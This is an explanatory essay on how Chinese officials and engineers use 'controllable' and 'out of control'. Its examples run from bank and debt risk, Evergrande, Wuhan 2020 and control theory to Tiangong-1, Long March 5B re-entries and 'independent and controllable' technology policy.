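An official who says "the risk is controllable" may be estimating the risk, promising that the state will act, and trying to calm people, often all in one sentence. Figures can support or undermine the estimate, but the official may want to calm people whatever the estimate is. The central bank is open about this aim. Its *China Monetary Policy Report* for the third quarter of 2021 listed "scientifically managing market expectations" as part of the bank's work.

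A central banker who says that banks are safe can help make that true, because depositors who believe it leave their money where it is. But if a health official says that a virus is under control, people who believe it go out more, which can help the virus spread and make the statement false. Panic does harm in an epidemic too, by filling hospitals with people who are not ill.

### Banks, local debt and property in 2026

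On 27 November 2026 the central bank, the People's Bank of China, published its annual financial stability report. In a summary that appeared in *National Business Daily*'s *People's Bank of China Releases China Financial Stability Report (2026)* (2026), the bank judged financial risks to be 整体收敛、总体可控, "converging as a whole and controllable overall", where "converging" means shrinking. The same summary ends with a promise to hold the "bottom line" of no systemic financial risk and to prevent 爆雷 (bàoléi), "exploding mines", slang for sudden financial failures.

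East Money's *Central Bank Releases China Financial Stability Report (2026)* (2026) gives some of the figures behind the estimate. The central bank rated 2,992 banks for the second half of 2025. Its 11 grades run from 1 (safest) to 10, followed by D for banks that have failed or that the authorities have taken over or closed.

| Zone | Grades | Banks | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1–5 | 1,454 | 92.9% |
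| Yellow | 6–7 | 1,295 | 5.1% |
| Red | 8–D | 243 | 2% |

About one bank in twelve was in the red zone, but those banks held only a fiftieth of the assets. All 21 national banks, with 71% of the assets, were in the green zone. The red-zone banks were also concentrated geographically. Twelve of the mainland's 31 provincial-level regions had none and another 11 had fewer than ten each, so at least 144 of the 243 red-zone banks must have been in the remaining eight. "Controllable overall" is therefore a fair description of the national figures, but it would be a poor one for some of those eight regions.

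The estimate also depends on what regulators can do to a weak bank. *Legal Daily* (2026) reported that the central bank can require a red-zone bank to raise capital, limit its growth and large loans, and reduce its leverage by a deadline. For healthier banks, it issues warnings and summons executives, which it calls 治未病, "treating the illness before it appears", a term from traditional medicine. Regulators have also merged many small banks. *Economic Daily*'s *Defusing Risks in Key Areas Proceeds in an Orderly Way* (2026) reported that the number of banking institutions under the financial regulator fell by 676 in 2025, to 3,619. A strong bank that absorbs a weak one immediately reduces the number of high-risk banks, though the weak bank's bad loans take longer to clear.

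Local governments borrowed outside their budgets through companies called local financing platforms. On 3 November 2026 the central bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, presented the *State Council Report on Financial Work* (2026) to the national legislature's standing committee. According to CCTV Finance (2026), Pan reported that the number of these platforms had fallen by 92% between March 2023 and September 2026, and that their operating debt had fallen by 79% by June 2026.

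Hu Hengsong's *Ten Years of Defusing Debt* (2026) is less reassuring. It puts the interest-bearing debt of such companies at about 70 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, half of China's annual GDP, and notes that some had fallen behind on their loans. The two accounts probably differ because 5,187 companies had formally stopped being platforms by mid-2026, and a company that leaves the official list may keep its debts.

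Hu nevertheless placed government debt, at 68.5% of GDP, in a "safe and controllable" range. That ratio leaves out the companies' commercial borrowing, which the government has no legal duty to repay. The finance ministry's figure is 73.2%, probably because it adds hidden local debt. Lu Yung-shan (2026) reported in *China Puts Last Year's Government Debt Ratio at 73.2%* that the International Monetary Fund's figure is far higher. A reader needs to know which debts the speaker counted before accepting that a debt is controllable.

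The phrase also tends to appear beside alarming numbers. When outstanding government bonds first passed 100 trillion yuan in June 2026, Yicai's *Official: China's Outstanding Government Bonds Pass 100 Trillion Yuan* (2026) described the risk as 总体可控. Two weeks later, local governments' special-purpose debt passed 40 trillion yuan. Yicai's *Local Special-Purpose Debt Passes 40 Trillion Yuan* (2026) again described the risk as "safe and controllable overall", although old problems kept recurring and needed reform.

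On property, the banks are again the main concern. One economist interviewed by *Economic Daily* said the housing market was going through a deep adjustment. Another wanted regulators to stop bad property loans from spreading to the financial system. These views are compatible, because a government can fail to stop a housing slump and still keep the banks solvent. The central bank had made the same distinction in its first public comments on Evergrande.

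### Evergrande, October 2021

By the autumn of 2021, China Evergrande, one of the country's largest property developers, could not pay its debts. Bloomberg's *China's central bank breaks silence on Evergrande* (2021) reported that on 15 October Zou Lan, head of the central bank's financial market department, called the risks to the financial system "controllable" and unlikely to spread. The fuller translation in China Banking News shows that Zou was judging the "risk spill-over effects for the financial sector". Zou did not call Evergrande's own position controllable, or that of its customers.

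Zou's reasons, as reported in Global Times' *Evergrande spillover risks 'controllable'* (2021), were that the company had assets of more than 2 trillion yuan, about 60% of them in development projects, and owed only a third of its debts to the financial sector. Zou also said the authorities were already pressing Evergrande to restart construction and protect home buyers, and had asked lenders to keep credit to the property sector stable. The estimate therefore assumed state intervention.

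On 17 October the central bank's governor, Yi Gang, expressed confidence that the risks were controllable, but he also listed missed payments, stalled building sites and doubts about whether buyers would get their flats on time. Caixin's *Central Bank Chief Says Evergrande Risks Are Controllable* (2021) described him as joining a "chorus" of officials reassuring investors and home buyers. Vice-premier Liu He went further and said, in Mizuho Bank (China)'s (2021) summary, that property had "individual problems" but that the risks were controllable overall and the market's healthy development had not changed.

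There were already signs of trouble beyond Evergrande. Investors worried that its cash shortage was spreading to other developers, and Mizuho noted that new-home prices had fallen in September in 36 of the 70 cities the government surveys.

Evergrande defaulted on its dollar bonds that December. Many other developers also defaulted, including Country Garden, an even larger builder, in 2023. In the summer of 2022, buyers of unfinished flats in dozens of cities threatened to stop paying their mortgages. A Hong Kong court ordered Evergrande's liquidation in January 2024, but no large Chinese bank collapsed.

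Zou's statement was defensible in October 2021 and has held up on the point it addressed. Liu's remark about healthy development was wrong. Readers who took both to mean that the property market would be fine had some excuse, because the officials spoke within days of each other and used the same word. But the figure that made the banks look safe should have worried Evergrande's other creditors. If the company owed a third of its debts to the financial sector, it owed the other two-thirds to people such as suppliers and home buyers. The risk was controllable for the banks partly because these creditors would bear so much of the loss.

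The banks' survival doesn't show how good the estimate was, because the state intervened and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. "Controllable" allows for intervention, so only a banking crisis that the government tried and failed to stop would have clearly refuted the claim. Calling a risk "controllable" was also something of a stock answer at the time. The same month, Pan, then a deputy governor, used 可控 to describe the effect of American interest-rate policy on China's currency market, according to a headline in *Financial Policy Information Weekly* (2021).

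### Wuhan, January 2020

Health officials use the longer phrase 可防可控 (kěfáng kěkòng), "preventable and controllable". The added 可防 means that people can still avoid infection if they and the authorities take precautions. On 19 January 2020, China's National Health Commission said the new coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan was 仍可防可控, "still preventable and controllable". It added that it had not found the source of the virus and did not fully understand how it spread. The date and wording of the "controllable" statement come from *Still Preventable and Controllable*, a user-made timeline on Time.Graphics that cites a BBC report.

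Scientists had the virus's first complete genome on 3 January, according to *A Novel Coronavirus Genome Identified in a Cluster of Pneumonia Cases* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), and on 9 January the WHO (2020) praised China for identifying a new virus so quickly. Scientists knew much less about how easily it spread between people. Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2020), summarising Wuhan's notices up to 5 January, reported 59 cases, seven of them serious, and no clear evidence of person-to-person transmission. That lack of clear evidence was weak grounds for confidence only three weeks into an outbreak. On the day the commission spoke, the WHO held that too little was known to draw firm conclusions about transmission.

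In private the commission was more worried. Its head, Ma Xiaowei, told provincial officials on 14 January 2020 that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003 and likely to become a major public health event, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained and reported on that April.

Wuhan's measures at the time were modest. Xinhua (2020) reported that on 19 January the city stepped up checks on people leaving and ordered disinfection and temperature checks in crowded places. It had set aside 800 hospital beds and planned to free 1,200 more.

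The reassurance lasted about a day. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, the respiratory specialist leading the commission's expert team, confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people, and on 23 January the authorities locked down Wuhan. A timeline of China's response posted by Japan's health ministry (MHLW) has the first stage ending on 19 January and the second beginning the next day.

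China had 201 confirmed cases on 20 January. By the end of 27 January the mainland had 4,515, with 106 deaths, according to China CDC's *Epidemic update and risk assessment of 2019 Novel Coronavirus* (2020). Much of the jump came from testing that was catching up with earlier infections, since the virus itself was spreading more slowly than the count was rising. *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan, China, of Novel Coronavirus–Infected Pneumonia*, by Li, Guan and colleagues, estimated from the first 425 confirmed cases in Wuhan that the epidemic was doubling about every 7.4 days and that people had been infecting close contacts since mid-December. Many of the people in the later count had probably caught the virus before the commission called it controllable.

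The statement is best described as a premature estimate, because nobody could judge whether an infection was controllable without knowing how readily it spread, and the commission admitted that it did not know. The statement was false if "controllable" meant controllable with thermometers and 2,000 beds. It is harder to call it false without that qualification, because China did stop the virus in Wuhan that spring by confining a city of 11 million people for 76 days. Few listeners would have imagined such a measure on 19 January.

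The reassurance was worse than premature, given what Ma had said five days earlier. It came just before the Lunar New Year holiday, when hundreds of millions of people travel, and gave them a reason not to change their plans. Officials did have reasons to avoid alarm. Zeng Guang, an adviser to the commission, defended the timing of the lockdown in China Daily's *Senior health expert addresses key concerns amid outbreak* (2020) by saying that such a decision involves much besides public health. Huang, Nie and Wei, three epidemiologists in Wuhan, also counted dispelling panic among the tools of epidemic control in *Reflections on the present response to the pneumonia associated with a novel coronavirus* (2020), but they wanted officials to do it with scientific information and to start control measures before anyone had identified the pathogen.

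### "It is controllable" and "ensure it is controllable"

When an official calls a risk controllable, readers can safely infer that the risk exists, that it is serious enough to need public comment, and that the authorities claim to have some means of containing it. The risk may still be large, some people exposed to it may be unsafe, and the official may be less calm in private. Officials also have a personal reason to prefer "controllable" to 失控, which may amount to a confession of failure.

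The statement deserves more trust when the speaker gives figures and says what is at risk, as Zou did, and less when the speaker admits to not knowing how the danger works. Readers can test it by asking who can control the risk, with what, and for whose benefit. Zou would have answered that regulators could control it by pressing Evergrande and keeping bank credit steady, for the benefit of the financial system. On 19 January the health commission could not have convincingly said what it would use to control the risk.

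确保风险可控 (quèbǎo fēngxiǎn kěkòng), "ensure that the risk is controllable", looks almost the same as "the risk is controllable", but it is an order or a commitment rather than a judgement. Evidence that the risk is out of control today would show the judgement to be wrong. It would not refute the order or commitment, and might well be the reason for giving the order.

Chinese makes it easy to confuse a judgement that risk is controllable with an aim to make it so, because 风险可控 has no tense and can stand as an item in a list. In *Economic Daily*, Li Xuhong, a professor at the Beijing National Accounting Institute, argued that local governments should build a debt system that is moderate in size, efficient, clear about responsibility and 风险可控. A hurried translator could turn this into a finding that local debt is under control, although Li was describing what the system should become. The neighbouring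 words usually show which meaning is intended. 总体 (overall), 仍 (still) and 目前 (at present) tend to introduce a judgement, while 确保 (ensure), 实现 (achieve) and 应 (should) introduce an aim. An official who wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" is also stating an aim, and readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether the official thinks AI is controllable now.

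## Machines that stop obeying

Engineers can sometimes settle whether a machine is controllable with a short calculation, whereas an official's claim that a debt or an outbreak is controllable can stay in dispute for years. The engineering term 可控性 (kěkòngxìng), "controllability", has two exact meanings. In control theory, it means that a system's inputs can steer it to any chosen state. In car safety, it means that people can still avoid an accident once something has gone wrong. 失控 is a looser term that covers both machines that no longer respond to their operators and processes that nobody was operating, such as a battery fire.

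### Controllability in control theory

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems, from thermostats to spacecraft. A system is controllable if its inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. Chinese textbooks call this property 可控性 or 能控性 (néngkòngxìng) interchangeably.

For a linear system, engineers write the state as a list of n numbers, x, and the inputs as another list, u. The state then changes according to

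dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where the matrix A describes how the system moves by itself and B describes how the inputs push it. To test for controllability, they set B, AB, A²B and so on, up to A^(n−1)B, side by side in one matrix. The system is controllable exactly when that matrix has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. B holds the directions in which the inputs push the state at once. AB holds the directions in which the system's own motion then carries those pushes. Powers of A beyond n−1 never add a new direction, so the list can stop there.

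Here are two systems, each with two state variables and one input.

| | Cart on a frictionless rail | Two identical rooms, one heating dial |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position p, velocity v | Temperatures a and b, measured from outdoors |
| Equations | dp/dt = v; dv/dt = u | da/dt = −a + u; db/dt = −b + u |
| A | Rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) | Rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| AB | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
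| Rank of [B, AB] | 2, so controllable | 1, so not controllable |

A push on the cart directly changes only its velocity, but velocity changes position, so well-timed pushes can bring the cart to any point at any speed. For the rooms, AB is −B, so it adds no new direction. Subtracting one room's equation from the other's gives d(a − b)/dt = −(a − b), which does not contain u. So the dial can warm both rooms, but if they start at the same temperature, it can never make one warmer than the other.

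The test establishes only that a suitable input exists. It doesn't limit how strong that input may be, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone is operating the system or knows what state it is in. A Chinese engineer who proves a system's 可控性 has therefore shown little about its safety; the controllable cart could still run somebody over. Failing the test doesn't mean that a system has gone 失控 either, since it may have one actuator too few. The uncontrollable rooms, for example, are harmless.

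### Controllability on the road

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and its Chinese counterpart, GB/T 34590, use the word differently. They define controllability (可控性) as the ability of the people involved, including the driver, passengers and anyone nearby, to avoid a particular harm by reacting in time. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a given driving situation and assign it to one of four controllability classes.

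| Class | Meaning | Who can usually avoid the harm | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone | The radio suddenly gets louder |
| C1 | Simply controllable | About 99% or more | The driver's seat shifts by itself |
| C2 | Normally controllable | About 90% or more | Anti-lock braking fails in an emergency stop |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than about 90% | The brakes fail |

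They combine this class with the severity of the possible injuries and the frequency of the driving situation. The result is a safety level from A to D, or none, which determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and test the part. If a malfunction could cause life-threatening injuries in a common situation, it requires level D, the strictest, when its class is C3, and level B when its class is C1.

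The grade applies to a machine that is already malfunctioning. A seat that moves by itself is 失控 in the first of Li Qiang's two dimensions because it no longer follows its rules, but it is still rated "simply controllable" because the driver can brake. Even a malfunction that 85% of drivers could handle without harm falls into the bottom class, C3, which is named 难以控制或不可控, "difficult to control or uncontrollable".

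### Cars, drones and aircraft

Chinese road-accident reports use 车辆失控 (chēliàng shīkòng), "the vehicle went out of control", for almost any departure from the driver's intended path. The phrase does not specify the cause, so the brakes may have failed, the road may have been icy, or the driver may have pressed the wrong pedal.

For drones, 失控 often means only that the radio link has dropped. Chinese manuals for drones made by DJI, the largest manufacturer, describe a function called 失控返航, "out-of-control return", which the English manuals call "Failsafe RTH" (return to home). When the drone loses the signal from its remote control, it flies back to its starting point by itself. The pilot has lost control, but the drone is working as designed. A literal translation of the label would make this safety feature sound like an emergency.

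In aviation, the accident category "loss of control in flight" applies whether or not the crew recovers. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell about nine kilometres before the pilots levelled it. Everyone on board survived. In 2009 the crew of Air France flight 447 stalled their Airbus over the Atlantic and never regained control, and all 228 people on board died.

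### Thermal runaway

热失控 (rè shīkòng), literally "heat out of control", is the Chinese term for thermal runaway. A crash, a short circuit or a manufacturing defect can overheat a lithium-ion cell and start chemical reactions that release more heat. These reactions speed up roughly exponentially as the temperature rises, but the cell loses heat only roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between it and its surroundings. Above a certain temperature, the cell produces heat faster than it can shed it. The separator between the electrodes melts, the resulting short circuit adds heat, and some cathode materials release oxygen, which makes the fire hard to smother.

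GB 38031, China's compulsory safety standard for electric-car batteries, defines 热失控 ("thermal runaway") as a chain of heat-releasing reactions that makes a cell's temperature rise uncontrollably (不可控). The 2020 edition gave an exact numerical threshold, which few uses of 失控 have. The temperature has to rise by at least 1°C per second for at least three seconds, and either the voltage has to fall by more than a quarter or the cell has to reach the maker's maximum operating temperature.

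The standard is based on the assumption that cells will sometimes fail. In its main test for this danger, engineers drive one cell into runaway, such as by heating it or piercing it with a nail, and see whether the runaway spreads to neighbouring cells. Under the 2020 edition, a battery pack could still catch fire if it warned the occupants at least five minutes before they were in danger. Regulators issued a much stricter edition in March 2025. The pack must now not burn or explode during at least two hours of observation, it must still raise an alarm, and its smoke must not harm the occupants. The new edition also adds a test of blows to the underside of the pack and another that short-circuits cells after 300 rounds of fast charging. It has applied to new models since 1 July 2026, and models that already had approval must comply by July 2027.

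Engineers give up the first cell and protect the others with barriers, cooling and vents, so they don't need a way to stop the runaway in that cell. The runaway is irreversible, but it ends when the reacting chemicals run out, usually within minutes, and it can release only the energy the cell contains. If the barriers fail, the whole car may burn and people may die, but the accident is still bounded, and the fire brigade can deal with what is left.

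Stix and colleagues measure persistence by how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but a process that nobody can interrupt may still be over in ten minutes, as when an aircraft enters a spin too close to the ground or a spent rocket stage begins to fall. Irreversibility alone therefore does not give 失控 its catastrophic sense, which also requires harm on the scale of humanity. A robot's "single-unit loss of control", a term from Chinese AI safety documents, is also a bounded accident, even if nobody can stop the robot in time.

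### Was Tiangong-1 out of control?

Tiangong-1, China's first space laboratory, went into orbit in September 2011. Its operators planned to bring it down in 2013 over an empty part of the South Pacific. China kept extending the mission until 16 March 2016, when ground controllers lost contact, probably because of a power failure (Pardini and Anselmo 2019, *Monitoring the Orbital Decay of the Chinese Space Station Tiangong-1*). The planned descent was now impossible, and the laboratory would sink through the thin upper atmosphere until it fell at a time and place nobody could choose.

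In a note to the UN Secretary-General dated 4 May 2017, China's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2017) stated that the craft had suffered 功能失效, "functional failure", on 16 March 2016. The note used neither 失控 nor its opposite, 受控 (shòukòng), "under control". It gave the craft's altitude (349 km) and rate of descent (about 160 metres a day), and described the risk of damage as very low.

Chinese newspapers were less careful. On 3 January 2018 the Chinese edition of Global Times quoted an unnamed Chinese space expert who said foreign reports that Tiangong-1 was 失控 were a rumour. The expert said the craft would brake several times and fall 受控 (under control) into a designated area of the South Pacific. The reporters also cited two weekly bulletins, in which the craft's average altitude had dropped from 289.1 to 286.5 km while its orientation stayed stable, and concluded that it had been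 descending under control all along.

Those figures do not show that. A loss of 2.6 km in a week is about 370 metres a day, close to the average of 389 metres a day that Pardini and Anselmo recorded the following month for a craft that was sinking only because of air resistance.

Within days Zhu Zongpeng, the chief designer of China's space laboratories, also denied that Tiangong-1 was out of control, in an interview with the Beijing newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The English versions differ on the key verb. In China Daily's *Tiangong I space lab in 'stable' orbit* (2018), Zhu said that scientists would "make it fall back to the Earth" in the first half of the year. In David's *China's Tiangong-1 space lab out of control statements* (2018), he expected "to allow it to fall". Only "make" implies that anyone was steering. The difference may come from the Chinese verb 让, which can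 mean either "make" or "let". In both versions Zhu also promised that the wreckage would land in a designated area of the sea.

Holger Krag, who headed the European Space Agency's space debris office, offered David a charitable explanation. China had told the UN in December 2017 that Tiangong-1 still had "stabilized attitude control", meaning control over the direction in which it pointed. Krag said that attitude control hardly affects the orbit, and that choosing where to come down requires a working propulsion system, which Tiangong-1 no longer had. A control theorist would likewise say that the remaining inputs, if any, could not steer the orbit.

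By the end of March, even the craft's attitude was in doubt. An article on Huanqiu, the Chinese website of Global Times, reported that German radar images showed the craft tumbling and "in fact out of control" (事实上失去控制). It noted that the Chinese space authorities had avoided saying 不受控 ("not under control"), although the term was accurate. Hours before re-entry, American and European forecasts placed its start on opposite sides of the Pacific, one near Chile and the other near eastern Australia.

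Tiangong-1 re-entered over the central South Pacific on 2 April 2018. A later commentary on Huanqiu treated this as proof that the Chinese guarantee had been sound, but the location was luck. A geomagnetic storm on the night of 18–19 March had heated and thickened the upper atmosphere, and Pardini and Anselmo calculated that it brought the expected re-entry forward by nearly 31 hours, or about twenty orbits.

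The denial was therefore wrong about steering, and the promise of braking manoeuvres was especially wrong. Chinese officials were right, though, that the danger was small. Pardini and Anselmo cite an estimate that any given person had less than one chance in a trillion of being hit. The chance that anyone would be hurt was closer to one in a thousand, about ten times the internationally accepted alert threshold, but 48 heavier objects had come down uncontrolled since the start of the space age without a confirmed casualty.

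Chinese specialists soon used the disputed word themselves, at least in English. The full title of *Gas-kinetic unified algorithm for computable modeling of Boltzmann equation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2019) includes the phrase "uncontrolled Tiangong-No.1 spacecraft". The paper's lead author works at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. In a technical journal, the word only indicated which equations applied.

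### The Long March 5B argument

On 29 April 2021 a Long March 5B rocket launched Tianhe, the first module of China's current space station. Most large rockets drop their main stage before it reaches orbit, but the Long March 5B's 20-tonne core stage enters orbit with the payload, then sinks until the atmosphere breaks it up.

The US military called this an "uncontrolled re-entry", according to the Oman Observer's *China says its rocket debris unlikely to cause any harm* (2021). Journalists soon used stronger language. Astronomy's *Chinese rocket booster will make uncontrolled fall to Earth* (2021) used the technical term in its headline but described the rocket as "now out of control" in its first sentence. DW's *China's uncontrollable rocket* (2021), despite its title, applied "uncontrolled reentry" to an American rocket as well, a SpaceX Falcon 9 stage that had broken up over the north-western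 United States a few weeks before.

On 7 May Wang Wenbin, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that it was common practice for upper stages to burn up on re-entry and that damage was extremely unlikely. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English transcript (2021), he added that the stage had been "deactivated". The Chinese phrase, in a bilingual version on the language-learning site Tingclass (2021), is 钝化技术处理, "passivation treatment", which means emptying the tanks and batteries so that a dead stage cannot explode in orbit. This is good practice, but a stage with no fuel cannot steer, so the measure Wang cited as reassurance also guaranteed an uncontrolled fall.

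Experts who spoke to Global Times (2021) dismissed "out of control" as an invented concept, saying that the returning parts of all spacecraft are unpowered and cannot be controlled. That is untrue, and the newspaper's own coverage contradicts it. Its 2018 article on Tiangong-1 described how ground staff steered the cargo ship Tianzhou-1 into a chosen part of the South Pacific. The Huanqiu commentary, published on 9 May, praised the controlled descent of Tiangong-2 in 2019. Russian controllers also brought the 129-tonne space station Mir down under control in 2001, by firing the engines of a docked cargo ship for 22 minutes.

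The stage came down on 9 May, and China reported that the debris fell in the Indian Ocean near the Maldives. EU SST (2021), the European Union's space-tracking service, independently estimated the time as 02:32 UTC, give or take 25 minutes, which fits the Chinese figure of 02:24. The commentary on Huanqiu called accusations of 失控 a practised Western smear and blamed NASA, among others. But NASA's statement, from its administrator, Bill Nelson, did not contain the phrase "out of control". Nelson accused China of "failing to meet responsible standards regarding their space debris", which is a complaint about conduct.

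The next day another spokesperson, Hua Chunying, described the descent as "natural orbital decay" and accused American media of a double standard, because they had compared the falling SpaceX debris to a light show. The Foreign Ministry was willing to use "out of control" about another country's politics. Its transcript of 10 May 2021 also records Hua's hope of keeping the situation in Myanmar from "spiraling out of control".

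### A technical category and an accusation

"Uncontrolled re-entry" means only that the operators could not choose where the object would come down. ISO's *Space systems* (2026), the current international standard on re-entry risk, covers missions that end in "controlled or uncontrolled re-entry" and treats the two as ordinary categories. Chinese engineers also have neutral terms. A 2014 review, *Engineering methods for reentry prediction of uncontrolled spacecraft and space debris*, calls such craft 无控, "without control". *Re-entry Casualty Risk of Space Vehicles and Future Technological Developments* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes 自然再入, "natural re-entry", from 主动离轨, "active de-orbiting".

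失控 also implies that somebody had control and lost it. That fits Tiangong-1, whose operators planned a controlled descent and then lost the means to carry it out, and the SpaceX stage, which had failed to complete a planned braking burn. It fits the Long March 5B stage badly, because the designers never gave it a way to aim its fall, so the Chinese objection was reasonable on that narrow point.

It was a weak defence against Nelson's criticism, though. An operator whose spacecraft breaks down has had bad luck, at least in part, whereas the designers of the Long March 5B accepted an uncontrolled fall every time it flew. The word therefore fits best in cases where people are less to blame. In July 2022 another Long March 5B stage came down in the same way, the third uncontrolled re-entry by a Chinese booster in three years, according to Fortune's *Chinese rocket debris hurtles back to Earth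 drawing NASA rebuke* (2022). More than 88% of the world's population lived under its possible path. Li, Li and colleagues work at the academy that develops the Long March rockets. They hope that future designers will bring such risks under a degree of 管控, "management and control", from the design stage, although the incidents listed for analysis in their abstract are all foreign.

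## Controllable technology as domestic supply and state oversight

In Chinese technology policy, 可控 (controllable) can refer to control over a technology's supply and upkeep. An IBM mainframe that has obeyed its operators and run a Chinese bank's accounts for ten years without a fault may still not count as controllable, because the bank cannot read its source code and depends on an American company to repair it.

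自主可控 (zìzhǔ kěkòng), "independent and controllable", describes technology that China can make and maintain without foreign permission. The broader phrase 安全可控 (ānquán kěkòng), "secure and controllable" or "safe and controllable", describes technology that meets security needs and whose risks can be contained, so a foreign product can in principle qualify.

Xi Jinping used both 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") and 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") in one sentence at a Politburo study session on the internet on 9 October 2016. He called for faster progress on a plan to substitute domestic, independent and controllable products (国产自主可控替代计划) in order to build a secure and controllable information technology system.

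自主 means being one's own master, and in 自主可控 it usually describes the country. But the same word also describes machines that act by themselves. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council listed 自主操控, "autonomous operation", among AI's new features. A translator who finds 自主可控 in an article about drones might therefore write "autonomous and controllable", which would make a remark about who makes the parts sound like a description of how the drone flies.

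### How supply became part of control

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to disclose American spy agencies' methods, which included planting code in exported American technology. Chinese regulators then tightened their rules on foreign equipment, and banks were among the first affected. On 3 September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other government departments told banks, in Document 39, to adopt 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") information technology.

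The document defines technology as 安全可控 if it meets the banks' information-security needs and its technology, outsourcing and supply-chain risks are 可控. The accounting firm KPMG reproduced this definition in the Chinese edition of its guide to the rules. Here 可控 describes the risks, much as it does when a central banker calls a debt risk controllable. The definition does not mention nationality.

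KPMG's explanation of the three risks shows why a supplier's nationality still mattered. To control technology risk, a bank must be able to identify and monitor faults in a product, so the vendor must give it enough knowledge and tools to inspect the product. Outsourcing risk includes the danger that a bank loses its own technical skills because outsiders run its systems. Supply-chain risk is the danger that an interruption in supply or a restriction on intellectual property leaves the bank without repairs, support or upgrades. Using several suppliers can protect a bank if one goes bankrupt, but the surest protection against a foreign government's ban is a domestic supplier.

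The regulators also distinguished the two phrases, calling for information technology in general to be 安全可控 and important systems, such as those that process accounts in real time, to be 自主可控. The English edition of KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015) describes the important systems as ones that "the organisation" can control independently, which makes the bank the independent party. The Chinese phrase leaves the party unnamed, and a reader who knew the policy background would probably think of China.

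### The bank quotas

Document 39 required each bank to increase its use of 安全可控 technology by at least 15% a year from 2015, reach at least 75% by 2019, and spend at least 5% of its annual IT budget on research into such systems. The 15% probably means percentage points, because five annual increases of 15 points add up to 75. If it meant 15% growth on the previous year's level, a bank would have needed to start at about 37% to reach 75%.

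The bank regulator and the industry ministry issued the details on 26 December 2014 in Document 317. Its appendix divided bank technology into 10 categories and 68 subcategories, each with its own test. King & Wood Mallesons, a law firm that advised banks on the rules, highlighted several requirements. Vendors generally needed research and service centres in China. For certain products, Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property, and for some the vendor had to file the source code with the regulator. The appendix thus added nationality conditions that were not in Document 39's definition.

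The regulators gave priority to replacing network equipment, storage and smaller servers, where alternatives were mature, and asked banks only to explore and research replacements for mainframes, operating systems and databases. Early in 2015 they also softened the tests. A vendor could now show proof that its software came from a lawful source instead of proof of independent ownership, and the regulators said that a product's country of origin was not a necessary consideration. KPMG concluded that a foreign vendor willing to open its core technology could still count as 安全可控. King & Wood Mallesons nevertheless saw an implicit preference for domestic vendors in the rules.

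### The foreign objections and the suspension

On 13 April 2015, 31 trade associations from the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere wrote to the Party's leading group for cyberspace affairs. In the letter, published by the American business council USCIB (2015), they said the guidelines required products that were "secure and controllable", Chinese-developed or Chinese-controlled. They argued that banks had every reason to buy secure systems and should choose for themselves, and that shutting out foreign technology would make Chinese networks less secure. They asked the leadership to suspend the guidelines in writing and hold a public consultation.

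"Chinese" was too narrow a translation of "controllable", because the definition allowed for foreign products, as the regulators had just confirmed. The associations still had good reason to read the appendix that way. Martina and Shih (2015), in *China suspends bank-technology rules that sparked backlash*, were more accurate in explaining the phrase as covering either products developed in China or products whose source code Chinese inspectors had seen.

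The letter cannot have caused the suspension, because the regulators issued their notice the same day. Washington had been pressing them for months, and Martina and Shih also found resistance inside China. Chinese banks ran their critical operations on IBM servers and Oracle databases, and one analyst pointed out that if domestic equipment failed, the bank would be blamed. Three days after the notice, Zhao Zeliang, a senior official at China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told foreign trade associations that parts of the guidelines did not fit China's national principles and needed revision. USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, a notice from one of the associations present, records that Zhao also expected the bank regulator to keep improving IT security.

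The notice suspended the tests and timetable in Document 317, but the regulators had not renounced the 75% target, which was in Document 39. Foreign associations were still submitting comments that September, according to SIFMA's *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases* (2015). In 2015 and 2016, China promised the United States that its "secure and controllable" policies for the commercial sector would not unnecessarily limit foreign suppliers' sales.

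### From the Cybersecurity Law to present usage

The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 June 2017, promotes network products that are 安全可信, "secure and trustworthy". When the law took effect, the Cyberspace Administration explained that this phrase meant the same as 自主可控 and 安全可控, although the new adjective had looked like a concession to foreign critics. It gave all three phrases at least three meanings: users must keep control of their data, users must keep control of their devices, and suppliers must not exploit users' dependence on a product to restrict their choices or force them to upgrade.

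This explanation makes control a right of the customer, so it would apply equally to Chinese and American suppliers that locked in their customers. It also blurs the distinction between 自主可控 and 安全可控, so readers can't assume that every Chinese official distinguishes the two terms. Trial rules on security reviews, which took effect the same day, required reviewers to examine a product's security and 可控性 (controllability). The risks to consider included illegal outside control of the product, interruption of its operation, weaknesses in its supply chain and abuse of users' dependence.

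Dependence on foreign suppliers became a more urgent problem in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the controls appeared at the time to threaten the future of Chinese AI, although stockpiles and redesigned chips limited their effect. This was the supply-chain risk of Document 39 on a national scale. 自主可控 is now a standard phrase for reducing that risk, and officials apply it to whole industrial supply chains as well as to products.

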